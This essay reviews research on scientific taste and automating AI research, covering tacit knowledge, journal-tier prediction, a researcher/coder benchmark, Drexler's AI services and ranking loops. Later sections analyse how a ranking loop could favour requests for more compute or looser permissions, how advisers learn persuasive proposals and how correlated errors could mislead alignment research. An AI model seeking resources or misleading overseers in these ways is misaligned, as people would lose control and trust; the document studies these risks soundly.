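Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it. Yet scientists search successfully all the time, and Polanyi concludes that "we can know things, and important things, that we cannot tell". On this account, seeing a good problem means sensing that some scattered facts belong together before you can say how. The problem is good if that sense proves right, and original if nobody else has it.

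The puzzle is weaker support than Polanyi thought. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a short reply, argues that one can escape it without appealing to tacit knowledge. For example, the team of three can say exactly that it wants a filter that beats unfiltered text by 2 points, without knowing which filter will do it. But a clear target doesn't explain why someone chose it over a hundred others, which is the choice that requires taste.

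Polanyi's better evidence comes from perception. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, compares discovery to recognising a face, which most people can do among thousands without being able to say how. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray, and their teachers can't put into words what the students finally learn to see. In an experiment Polanyi cites, Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't identify the syllables when asked. Polanyi thought scientific hunches work in much the same way, and that no rules can therefore account for how someone finds a good idea to start an inquiry.

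Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argued that newcomers have to learn the methods of science as apprentices to a master because nobody can fully formulate those methods. He also opposed directing research from the centre. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching one part and adding a piece whenever an opening appears. Under a single director, he argued, the whole group could achieve only what that one person could manage.

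Part of the jigsaw argument is about attention. One director couldn't watch every part of a large puzzle even if everyone could state everything they knew. The scientists in Polanyi's account also keep track of one another mainly by reading published results, so he can't have thought that everything useful for choosing a problem has to come from a scientist's own lab work.

### What the laser builders couldn't learn from papers

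*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or someone had moved between the two laboratories. One group made what it believed was an exact copy, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

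The inventors couldn't have written complete instructions even if they had wanted to, because they didn't fully understand the laser. One developer had four contradictory theories of how it worked. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that followed this advice found the machining impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly by hand, and a third used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

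In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains what many of the builders had missed. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Once somebody had noticed that the wire's length mattered, the requirement could be stated in one sentence.

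The study is also mostly about carrying out a project. Most of the British groups had learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that the laser was possible and had already decided to build one, but they lacked the knowledge to make it work. A director choosing projects for them would have needed to know that visiting a working laser greatly improved the odds, but wouldn't have needed the skill to build one.

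A later case is closer to taste, because the researchers had to decide whether to persist. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists in Moscow who had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for far longer than anyone in the West had managed to measure. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit reproduced the result, but the Glasgow team had seen how carefully the Russians worked and were convinced that they were right. The team kept trying through months of failures and succeeded in June 1999, when the same Russian visited again.

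Someone who had only the measurements would have seen nothing but failures outside Moscow and might well have stopped. The visits gave the team a reason to go on. But the team could have told a director in one sentence that the Russians were careful and probably right. If the Russians had been wrong, the same trust would have prolonged a hopeless search.

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact. In the team's filter project, they might look like this.

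| Kind of knowledge | Example | How a director could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: people withhold it or have no room for it | A trick that makes the runs faster | Ask for it |
| Mismatched salience: neither side knows what the other needs to hear | The engineer doesn't think the missing tables are worth reporting | Ask many questions |
| Ostensive: words don't convey it | What the discarded pages look like | Look at some |
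| Unrecognised: people do something without knowing that it matters | The engineer always removes very short pages first | Compare the work of two engineers |
| Uncognised: people do something without knowing how | Telling at a glance that a page is spam | Learn from many of the engineer's verdicts |

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three broader kinds. Relational knowledge, which covers the first four rows of the table, is knowledge people could describe if they took the trouble. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle, and hardly matters when every experiment runs on a computer. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it, as Taber explains in a review of the book.

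Collective knowledge matters for taste because the importance of a result depends partly on what researchers in the field care about. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group knows anything as a group. On either view, researchers pick up a field's concerns from colleagues, talks and papers, so a director can keep up with those concerns without running experiments.

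### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be separated"

Neither Polanyi nor Collins set out to prove that research directors must do experiments, but their work suggests an argument for it:

1. Choosing experiments well depends partly on knowledge that researchers cannot state.
2. They acquire this knowledge by doing research, or by working beside people who do it.
3. A written report contains only what its writer can state.
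4. So someone who chooses experiments from reports lacks some of the knowledge that good choices need.
5. So separating the choice of experiments from carrying them out makes the choices worse.

The weak point in the argument is the step to the fourth line. Knowledge that researchers can't state won't be in their reports, but the person reading the reports may already have it. A scientist who stopped running experiments ten years ago still has whatever feel for the work they gained from running them. The mentor who scores ideas from 1 to 10 in Olah's exercise is in the same position.

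In one of Polanyi's own examples, the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh reported in 1947 that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it, which would have been revolutionary if true. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing. Although they couldn't state their reasons, they reached this judgment from a published paper.

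People can also rank proposals without explaining their judgments. Someone who can't describe a friend's face can still say whether each of a hundred photographs shows that friend, and another person can learn to recognize the friend from those answers. Polanyi makes the same point about students who learn to identify rocks and diseases from specimens, and so learn something their teachers couldn't put into words. The formulas that Goldberg fitted to clinicians' judgments captured this kind of knowledge crudely, and a language model might capture it better.

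A narrower version of the argument still holds. Some unstated knowledge may be specific to one project and come only from working on it, such as the engineer's feel for how the filter goes wrong. Neither a director's past experience nor a record of other people's verdicts will supply that knowledge.

### Learning from journals' decisions

Journals have left a long record of editorial decisions that nobody can fully explain. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, by Gong, Li and Zhou, treats this record as an example of what Collins calls collective knowledge. They took articles published after June 2025 and reduced each to a pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, results, authors and journal. A judge then had to say which of four journal tiers the article had been published in.

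The study covered eight social sciences and, in one of them, management, compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The comparison used 120 pitches, 30 from each of four journal tiers. The trained models had learned from 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| Average of 11 leading models without this training | 31.1% |
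| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 leading models | 38.8% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journals' decisions | 59.2% |

The best trained model was the small Qwen3-4B. It beat the experts by a wide margin, but the comparison is a little uneven because the experts' 41.6% covers only the 89 pitches on which their vote wasn't tied. About three experts rated each pitch. In the other seven fields, which had no human judges, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

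The table also overstates how much training improved the models' ability to rank. A judge can put pitches in the right order and still get most of the tiers wrong by being too generous. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A more relevant test of ranking is whether a model can tell which of two pitches came from the higher tier. When Gong, Li and Zhou tested this on 300 pairs, training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, from 76.0% to 84.3%, while GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% without training. The experts probably also had more trouble with tiers than with order, since they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the tiers.

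Gong, Li and Zhou also trained a model to reason in words before answering, rewarding it for correct tiers. It scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to give the tier directly. They take this as a sign that such judgment is hard to break into stated steps. This fits Polanyi's view, although they tried only one version of the training.

Copying journals' choices leaves out much of research taste. The editors saw finished papers, so their decisions also reflect methods and results, which a researcher choosing a project doesn't yet have. Every pitch in the study came from published work, so the study included no ideas that failed or were abandoned. The labels don't cover cost, which experiment to run next or when to stop. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that the models may also inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant approaches. Polanyi defines an original problem as one whose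 promise nobody else can see, so past decisions would help least in recognising it.

The record also goes out of date. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 was right on 46.7% of the management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The version trained on older papers rated far too many pitches as exceptional, apparently because standards had risen. A laboratory that relied on such a model would therefore need people to keep making new judgments to train it on.

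### TasteVal's Researcher and Coder

Learning from past verdicts can't supply knowledge that comes only from working on the current project. Jaffe and Sherburn tested fairly directly how much that knowledge matters. TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published the instructions for a ninth task that they left out, which resembles the team's work on web text. The goal is to select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts good-quality text, averaged over the languages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

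An experiment goes as follows:

1. The Researcher, the person or model under test, describes an experiment in words. A sensible first one gives each language an equal share without any filtering.
2. A monitoring program rejects the description if it dictates code or leaves research decisions to the Coder.
3. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiment. It may not add experiments of its own.
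4. The Coder reports the results without explaining them or suggesting what to do next.
5. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment.

The Researcher never sees the code, but can watch the training curves, cancel an experiment, and question another model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress. Under these rules, the engineer could not have included the suspicion about missing tables in a report. The Researcher could have asked for a breakdown of the discarded pages, but only if it had thought to do so.

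Each attempt ends after it has used one GPU for 40 hours or run for 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget as the models and no AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline, which is a demanding standard because each model's result is an average over six attempts per task.

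The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much GPU time two researchers need to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and a model first reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same machine, but it doesn't mean that half as many machines would be enough, because the experiments run one after another and each can build on the last.

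The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Its final scores were only slightly better than the experts', averaging 1.14 on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

This result doesn't show that separating the roles is harmless, because the experts had to work through the Coder too, and the arrangement may have hampered them more. In the best expert attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejected human descriptions left out something the Coder needed. Rejections used no GPU time and became rarer with practice, so they may have done little damage. But the experts also asked the Liaison far more questions, seemingly because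 they missed being able to look at their experiments directly, as they were used to doing. They asked a median of 28 questions per attempt, while about a third of the models' attempts included no questions and the rest had a median of 4.

### How much the separation could cost

In a fairer test, Jaffe and Sherburn used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in both arrangements. It attempted all eight tasks six times as a Researcher working through the Coder, and six times as a single agent that wrote its own code and read its own logs.

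| Arrangement | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Researcher and Coder | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| One agent doing both | 0.80 | 0.38 to 1.80 |
| Ratio of the first to the second | 1.05 | 0.69 to 1.67 |

The best estimate is that separating the roles made almost no difference, but the interval is wide. If the separate pair reaches a given score in 40 hours, the interval for a single agent that does its own coding runs from about 28 hours (45% more efficient) to about 67 hours. Separation is therefore unlikely to halve a model's efficiency on tasks like these, but the test can't rule out a loss of a fifth or a quarter.

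Even the largest loss in that range is small compared with the pace of improvement. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a 45% gain equals about seven weeks of progress. A laboratory with another reason to separate the roles, such as wanting to check every experiment before it runs, might accept that loss.

The two arrangements also differed in ways whose effects could have cancelled out. The single agent ran about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase chance improvements in the validation score. Seeing the code may have helped it, and not having to write out each experiment in full for someone else may have hurt it just as much. The single agent's model use cost about half as much, and it was set to reason at greater length when writing code than the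 Coder was.

The test removed contact with the current project but not the skills the model already had. Opus 4.8 can write such code itself, and as the Researcher it was directing a copy of itself. It was more like a senior scientist who no longer codes than like someone who never learned. No expert attempted a task without the Coder either, so the test doesn't measure how much people lose when they can't do the work themselves. The question therefore remains open for people, whom Polanyi and Collins were writing about.

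Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the task, a written description of the experiment and earlier results from the same attempt. Always guessing that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale that adjusts for how much scores had been moving. Chance variation between repeated runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible, and the models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that limit. Some of the remaining error may come from details of the code that the descriptions didn't specify but that a researcher who wrote the code would know.

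### Given problems and quick feedback

TasteVal gives every Researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the ability Polanyi cared about most, which is noticing that a problem exists. It also leaves little room for originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods.

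Feedback on these tasks is also unusually quick and clear, because scoring typically takes under ten minutes and has little noise. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks. The Researchers knew their work would be scored but not how, and they saw no scores while working. Both models' multipliers fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores as they worked, so the lower multipliers also don't show how the models would compare with people under the same restrictions.

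Both models usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Most research outside benchmarks requires deciding what to measure, which is itself a matter of taste.

The Researcher, Opus 5.5, proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and could read every earlier report before designing the next one. Its success therefore supports separating the choice of experiments from carrying them out, but it isn't evidence for ranking a list of proposals once and working down it. The closest evidence on that is Kanke's finding that fresh readers of written descriptions forecast results about as well as the agents that had written them. The Researcher can also order a small trial whenever it needs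 one, and in Foster and colleagues' study, written summaries of such trials helped a judge a great deal.

### Noise and half-finished experiments

The experts still did better in some respects. In the strongest attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later disregarded any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it had no good way to tell a small improvement from luck.

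For example, the fourth run of the team's filter beat unfiltered text by 0.3 points. If repeated runs of the same program have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a lead of 0.3 is very weak evidence that the filter helps. A director who takes that lead at face value may spend another 500 hours because of it.

Experts were also more willing to cancel an experiment before it finished. In the best expert attempts, they cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and 3% for Fable 5.1. Experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 grouped several training runs into one experiment and rarely stopped it except for a bug.

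More thinking time seems to change this. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking during each experiment until the experiment finished or the model had written 200,000 tokens. This version often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the results that would make it stop an experiment. It cancelled 15% of its experiments, up from 6%, and its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. It cost 53% more to run.

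The experts showed both of these strengths while working through the Coder, so they could use them without working on the code themselves. The experts may have learned them by doing experiments, perhaps after being fooled by a lucky run, which would fit Polanyi's account. But "repeat the first run before trusting a small gain" is easy to write down, and a laboratory could put it in a model's instructions.

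## Building a research programme out of bounded ranking steps

Jaffe and Sherburn's Researcher never touched the code, but it was still a single model that read every report and chose every next step. A laboratory could divide the work further by having one program write proposals, another rank them and a third carry out the top-ranked one. Each program would retain no memory of what it had done. Whether this arrangement could direct research is part of a debate about whether advanced AI has to take the form of agents, which has been under way since at least 2011.

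### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could automate AI research without any one system being in charge of it. Research and development consists of loosely coupled tasks, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and searching for better model architectures, and a separate service with bounded resources can do each bounded task. Drexler calls the collection comprehensive AI services, which include the service of developing new services. The collection could build an agent with long-term goals but wouldn't need one.

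Drexler doesn't discuss research taste by name, but does describe how research direction is chosen. People set objectives and assess results from outside the research loop, so the loop never has to wait for them. Inside the loop, management components use people's feedback to allocate resources to productive work. People keep the large strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

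The part of the proposal closest to ranking is an engineering design service. It generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and stores new ones in a shared library. The scores depend heavily on the simulator. An engineer can simulate a bridge before anyone builds it, but for most research proposals the nearest equivalent is a pilot experiment or a model's forecast, and both are less reliable.

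Drexler also considers how an adviser's incentives could distort its advice. Suppose a plain proposal would be worth 5 if the director ran it, and the director accepts such proposals 40% of the time. A flashy one would be worth 3, and the director accepts those 90% of the time. If developers reward the adviser for the value it adds overall, it will learn to write flashy proposals, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 0.4 × 5 = 2. If they reward it for how well a proposal would turn out once accepted, the plain proposal scores 5 and the flashy one 3, so the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. This remedy is harder to apply in research, because nobody sees the results of proposals the director turned down.

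### What Ngo and Gwern say about choosing directions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts that complex tasks divide so neatly. While writing the comments, Ngo had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and kept revising it. Ngo couldn't see how to divide that understanding between services, or how a service that had it would pass it to an essay-writing service. A research director's picture of a project seems similar, because it draws on many results at once and every new result can change it.

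Ngo's other objection is that an overseer trained to combine the services might have goals of its own and use the services to pursue them. It would need broad knowledge of the world to allocate many services to a large, unfamiliar task, and it might take arbitrarily long to carry out a complex plan. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could also be made of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well such an overseer could compete with a unified one, which is close to the question of whether separate rankings can match a good director.

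The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give answers will lose to systems that act, even at purely intellectual work. The reason bears directly on research taste: choosing what data to collect is itself an action, and whoever chooses well learns faster. Suppose the team wants to know how strict its filter can become before it starts to do harm, on a scale from 0 to 100. A list of runs fixed in advance would need 99 settings to find the turning point to the nearest unit. If the team picks each setting after seeing the last result, and halves the range each time, it needs only seven. (Noisy results would raise both numbers.)

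This argument is strong against ranking a list once and working down it, but much weaker against a programme that ranks again after every result, because that programme also adapts. However, such a programme chooses its next observation based on the last one, which on Gwern's account already makes it partly an agent.

Gwern's short proof that agents are at least as good as tools is that an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. Kirgis and colleagues' agents hadn't learned this about research. They dropped their best ideas within hours and then polished papers that weren't worth finishing.

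Gwern and Ngo also expect people to lose control of direction gradually. If people's decisions take up half of each research cycle, Gwern's argument implies that speeding up everything else can at most double the pace, so a competitor that removes the people gains a great deal. Ngo adds that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice has no further role. Drexler argues instead that strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and that people can still choose quickly from a menu of good options when they need to. His argument is more convincing for a laboratory whose experiments take weeks, where an afternoon's deliberation adds little delay, than for one whose experiments take ten minutes.

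### One cycle of an assembled programme

The team of three could build such a programme for its work on web text. People write the objective, which is to prepare text so that a small model trained on it scores as well as possible, and they set the budget of 1,000 hours. The list begins with the half-finished filter and the three new proposals, each of which needs 500 hours. One cycle might go like this:

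1. The proposer reads the objective and the record of past work. It suggests a 20-hour pilot to count how many of the pages that repeat another page's meaning also repeat its wording.
2. The ranker reads the whole list and puts the pilot first, because its result could change the order of the others.
3. The executor runs the pilot and finds an overlap of 90%.
4. The store adds a dated entry with the result, the program it started from and the hours used.
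5. The continuation rule checks whether the team has committed itself to any project. It hasn't, so every candidate goes back on the list. The description of the project on repeated meaning now includes the 90% overlap.

Fresh copies of the proposer and ranker then start the next cycle with 980 hours left. Two 500-hour projects no longer fit, so unless one of them can shrink, a 20-hour pilot has kept the team from running a whole project. None of the steps would reveal this problem alone, and a ranker that is given the hours each candidate needs but not the hours remaining will miss it.

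Because the copies forget, anything that later decisions depend on has to be in the store.

| What must persist | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The objective | Each proposer works towards its own guess |
| Results, with dates and starting programs | The ranker repeats a failure or misreads a gain |
| Rejected proposals and the reasons | The proposer submits them again |
| The remaining budget | A cheap pilot crowds out a project |
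| Commitments and their end dates | The next ranker drops a project halfway |
| Permissions | The executor spends hours or changes files that it shouldn't |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that keep such records and argues that calling the records memory is misleading. A stored item can authorise an action long after anyone last considered it. If the store holds a commitment to spend 500 hours on the filter, the executor will spend them, even if every new ranker would prefer something else. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more readily, and that a procedure learned from one success can run again where it no longer fits.

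Mistakes in the store are also hard to undo. Suppose the team discovers that its test data had leaked into the filter's third run. Later rankings relied on that entry and the executor acted on them, so correcting the entry isn't enough. To repair the damage, the team would need the store to have recorded which entries each decision used. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving such records than to governing them or recovering from errors.

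### Whether the loop is an agent

Every call in this programme is short, but the programme as a whole clearly pursues a goal, at least in a weak sense. If the project on wording fails, the next cycle tries another route to the same objective. Someone who saw only the sequence of experiments couldn't tell whether one agent with a long memory had chosen them. The research agents in earlier sections are also language models that reread stored text, so if they count as agents, it is hard to see why a programme that divides the rereading among several roles would not.

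The more worrying sense of "agent" is a system that seeks resources and influence because they help with almost any goal. The ranking step could produce this behaviour even if no component had that aim. Suppose the proposer suggests asking the university for another 1,000 hours of computing time. Extra hours would help with almost any objective, so an accurate ranker would put the request near the top. The same goes for a proposal to loosen the executor's permissions. Training could strengthen the tendency if developers rewarded the ranker for results that came many cycles later. The judges in Foster and colleagues' study already estimate which draft will lead to the best score after several more rounds.

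Drexler concedes part of this, accepting that societies and organisations may be drawn towards such resource-seeking goals, although the report's general argument is that intelligence alone doesn't produce them. A company can pursue growth for decades even though every employee works limited hours and eventually leaves. Drexler also accepts that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for more study of how agent-like behaviour could emerge from interacting services.

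The argument against calling the loop an agent is that people can easily change it. The objective is a line in a file, and if someone edits it, the next cycle works towards the new objective. No component works to preserve the old one. The budget also runs out on a known date. Drexler points out that no component has the task of improving itself or steering the world as a whole, and that developers who optimise a service for its task will tend to remove anything irrelevant to it. Successive halving also pursues the best score through many rounds, and nobody worries that it has goals of its own.

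Whether the loop is an agent in the worrying sense seems to depend mainly on what may appear on the list and who may write to the store. If the proposer can suggest changes to the budget, the permissions or the objective, an accurate ranker will sometimes rank them highly, however brief each call is. If only people can make those changes, the loop can still search hard for a better filter but has much less opportunity to expand its own powers. Starting each call without memory of the last provides little protection, because the store carries information between calls. The store also helps with oversight, because people can read it to see why the programme is doing what it does, at least while the entries are few and clear enough to follow.

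### Co-Scientist and DeepScientist

Google's Co-Scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, is built around ranking. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. Several AI components propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs, and others combine or refine the winners. The comparisons give each hypothesis a rating, as games do for chess players. A hypothesis rated *d* points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

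Each hypothesis gets a single rating based on comparisons with other hypotheses. That number can't show that the top two hypotheses are nearly the same idea, and Co-Scientist uses a separate component to group similar ones. The ratings also record the judges' opinions rather than the results of laboratory experiments, which people carry out. More comparisons make the ratings more stable, but if the judges share a mistake, more comparisons will only reinforce it.

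DeepScientist, which researchers at Westlake University released in 2025, is built around a memory of findings. It scores each new idea for its likely usefulness, its quality and its value for exploration, then tests the most promising ones and adds the results to the memory. Ideas that succeed move on to more demanding tests. In over 20,000 GPU hours, it generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and produced 21 that its developers counted as advances. That is roughly one advance per 50 tests, or one per 950 GPU hours. With so few successes, the record of failures is valuable because a system without one could easily use its GPU time repeating failed ideas.

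Between calls, Co-Scientist therefore keeps ratings and criticism of untested ideas, a kind of judgment that proved unreliable when Si and colleagues had people carry the ideas out. DeepScientist's later choices can respond to the results of earlier tests. This makes its outer loop look more like an agent and probably makes it better at research.

People chose the question for both systems, so neither system had to decide whether its question was worth asking. A scientist writes Co-Scientist's goal. DeepScientist's developers chose its three tasks, which included detecting text written by AI, and for each one gave it an existing human method to improve on.

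### Proposals that crowd together

A ranker can choose only from what the proposer offers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, using five language models in five agent designs. In each run, they gave the agent five related papers and asked for something novel. They then represented the meaning of each idea and human paper as a numerical vector and measured the distances between the vectors.

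| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more similar to each other, and to the five papers they started from, than the human papers were. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas posed a research question absent from those five papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. A programme built on such a proposer could run for years and rarely change its question, however good its ranker was.

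The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems. They had to build on five related papers, whereas a human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited one of them, possibly in passing. Researchers, and usually journal reviewers, had also screened the ideas in the human papers, while the AI set included every valid idea. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers.

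GPT-5.4 was also the only model whose ideas lay close to human papers that were cited as often as real follow-on work. A ranker that used this measure to choose between the models would therefore pick GPT-5.4, even though its ideas were the least varied. The measure is also weak evidence, since a human paper's citations correlated at only 0.155 with those of its neighbours.

The tournament doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. Ideas from Tang and Yang's version of Co-Scientist were 0.563 apart on average, slightly more than the 0.546 for a model that wrote each idea in a single pass. But each tournament compared only ideas from the same run, while the ranker in a research programme would choose among ideas from different runs. In Kanke's study, auditors preferred obvious follow-ups, so a central ranker might well narrow the range further. A laboratory could reserve part of its budget for proposals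 far from anything in the store, though someone would still have to judge which of them make sense.

### Ten copies of one ranker

Averaging the scores of several rankers seems a cheap way to remove their errors. If each ranker's error has variance σ², and any two rankers' errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* rankers has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Ten rankers with independent errors cut the variance to a tenth of a single ranker's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.64, about what 1.6 independent rankers would achieve, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.6. Copies of one model have learned from the same data and are likely to share many errors. Using different models would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which is closer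 than human papers were to each other.

The problem gets worse if the same model fills every role. Suppose the proposer overlooks a flaw in an experiment, and the ranker and the executor would each miss such a flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss the flaw 4% of the time. If they share a blind spot, both miss the flaw 20% of the time, and the store then holds a false result that later cycles build on.

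Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when AI systems research how to make their successors safe, shared errors could mislead people even if each study is sound. Suppose each of ten results is twice as likely if the next system is safe as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, ten independent results make it 99.9% likely that the system is safe. If all ten depend on the same questionable test, they may be worth little more than one result, which gives 67%. A program that checks the studies one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

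Training can also hide errors. If developers reward research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as hard to supervise because it involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, and the argument is stronger for subjects where errors surface late. A test score soon exposes a bad idea about web text, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes a powerful system is safe might not find out until after it has released the system.

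Drexler expected services to check one another, and stressed that this requires diverse and independent systems. Assigning several roles to the same model doesn't meet that requirement.

### Good steps that never finish a project

Even an accurate ranker can direct a programme badly if it ranks steps by the wrong criterion. Suppose a hard project has five stages of 100 hours each and is worth 100, but only when all five are complete. Small improvements are worth 5 each and also take 100 hours. If the ranker favours whichever step will add the most value by the end of the cycle, it picks a small improvement every time, and after 1,000 hours the team has gained 50. The team would have gained 125 by finishing the hard project and then making five small improvements.

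Asking rankers to value the whole remaining project fixes this, because the hard project then earns 20 per stage. But each cycle uses a fresh ranker, and rankers vary. Suppose each one has an 80% chance of preferring the hard project, and an interrupted project has to start again because the data or the code has changed. The chance of completing all five stages without interruption is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each ranker is usually right. A recorded commitment like Station's would prevent these interruptions, but at the risk of spending 500 hours on a project that the first ranker had misjudged.

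A project can collect small successes without reaching its aim. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues report that their agents made a few minor discoveries that interested the researchers who wrote the original papers. One was that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more widely. A ranker that scored each result separately would have given the agents credit for this finding, even though they never substantively answered the questions they had been given.

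Someone therefore has to review the whole sequence of steps as well as each one, for example by checking every few weeks how much of the budget has gone to work that is still unfinished. Another bounded service could do this, but it would need criteria for what counts as finished.

### What laboratories delegate

Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and the main directions while agents run experiments and optimise measurable quantities. At a later stage, agents propose new lines of research and people act much like a funding body, judging results and allocating resources. Laboratories in 2026 seem to be at the early stage. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that agents were setting research agendas. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise report that people still set the direction of their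 work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cautions that its results may not apply to open-ended research. As in DeepScientist's tasks, people had already turned each concern into a measurable score.

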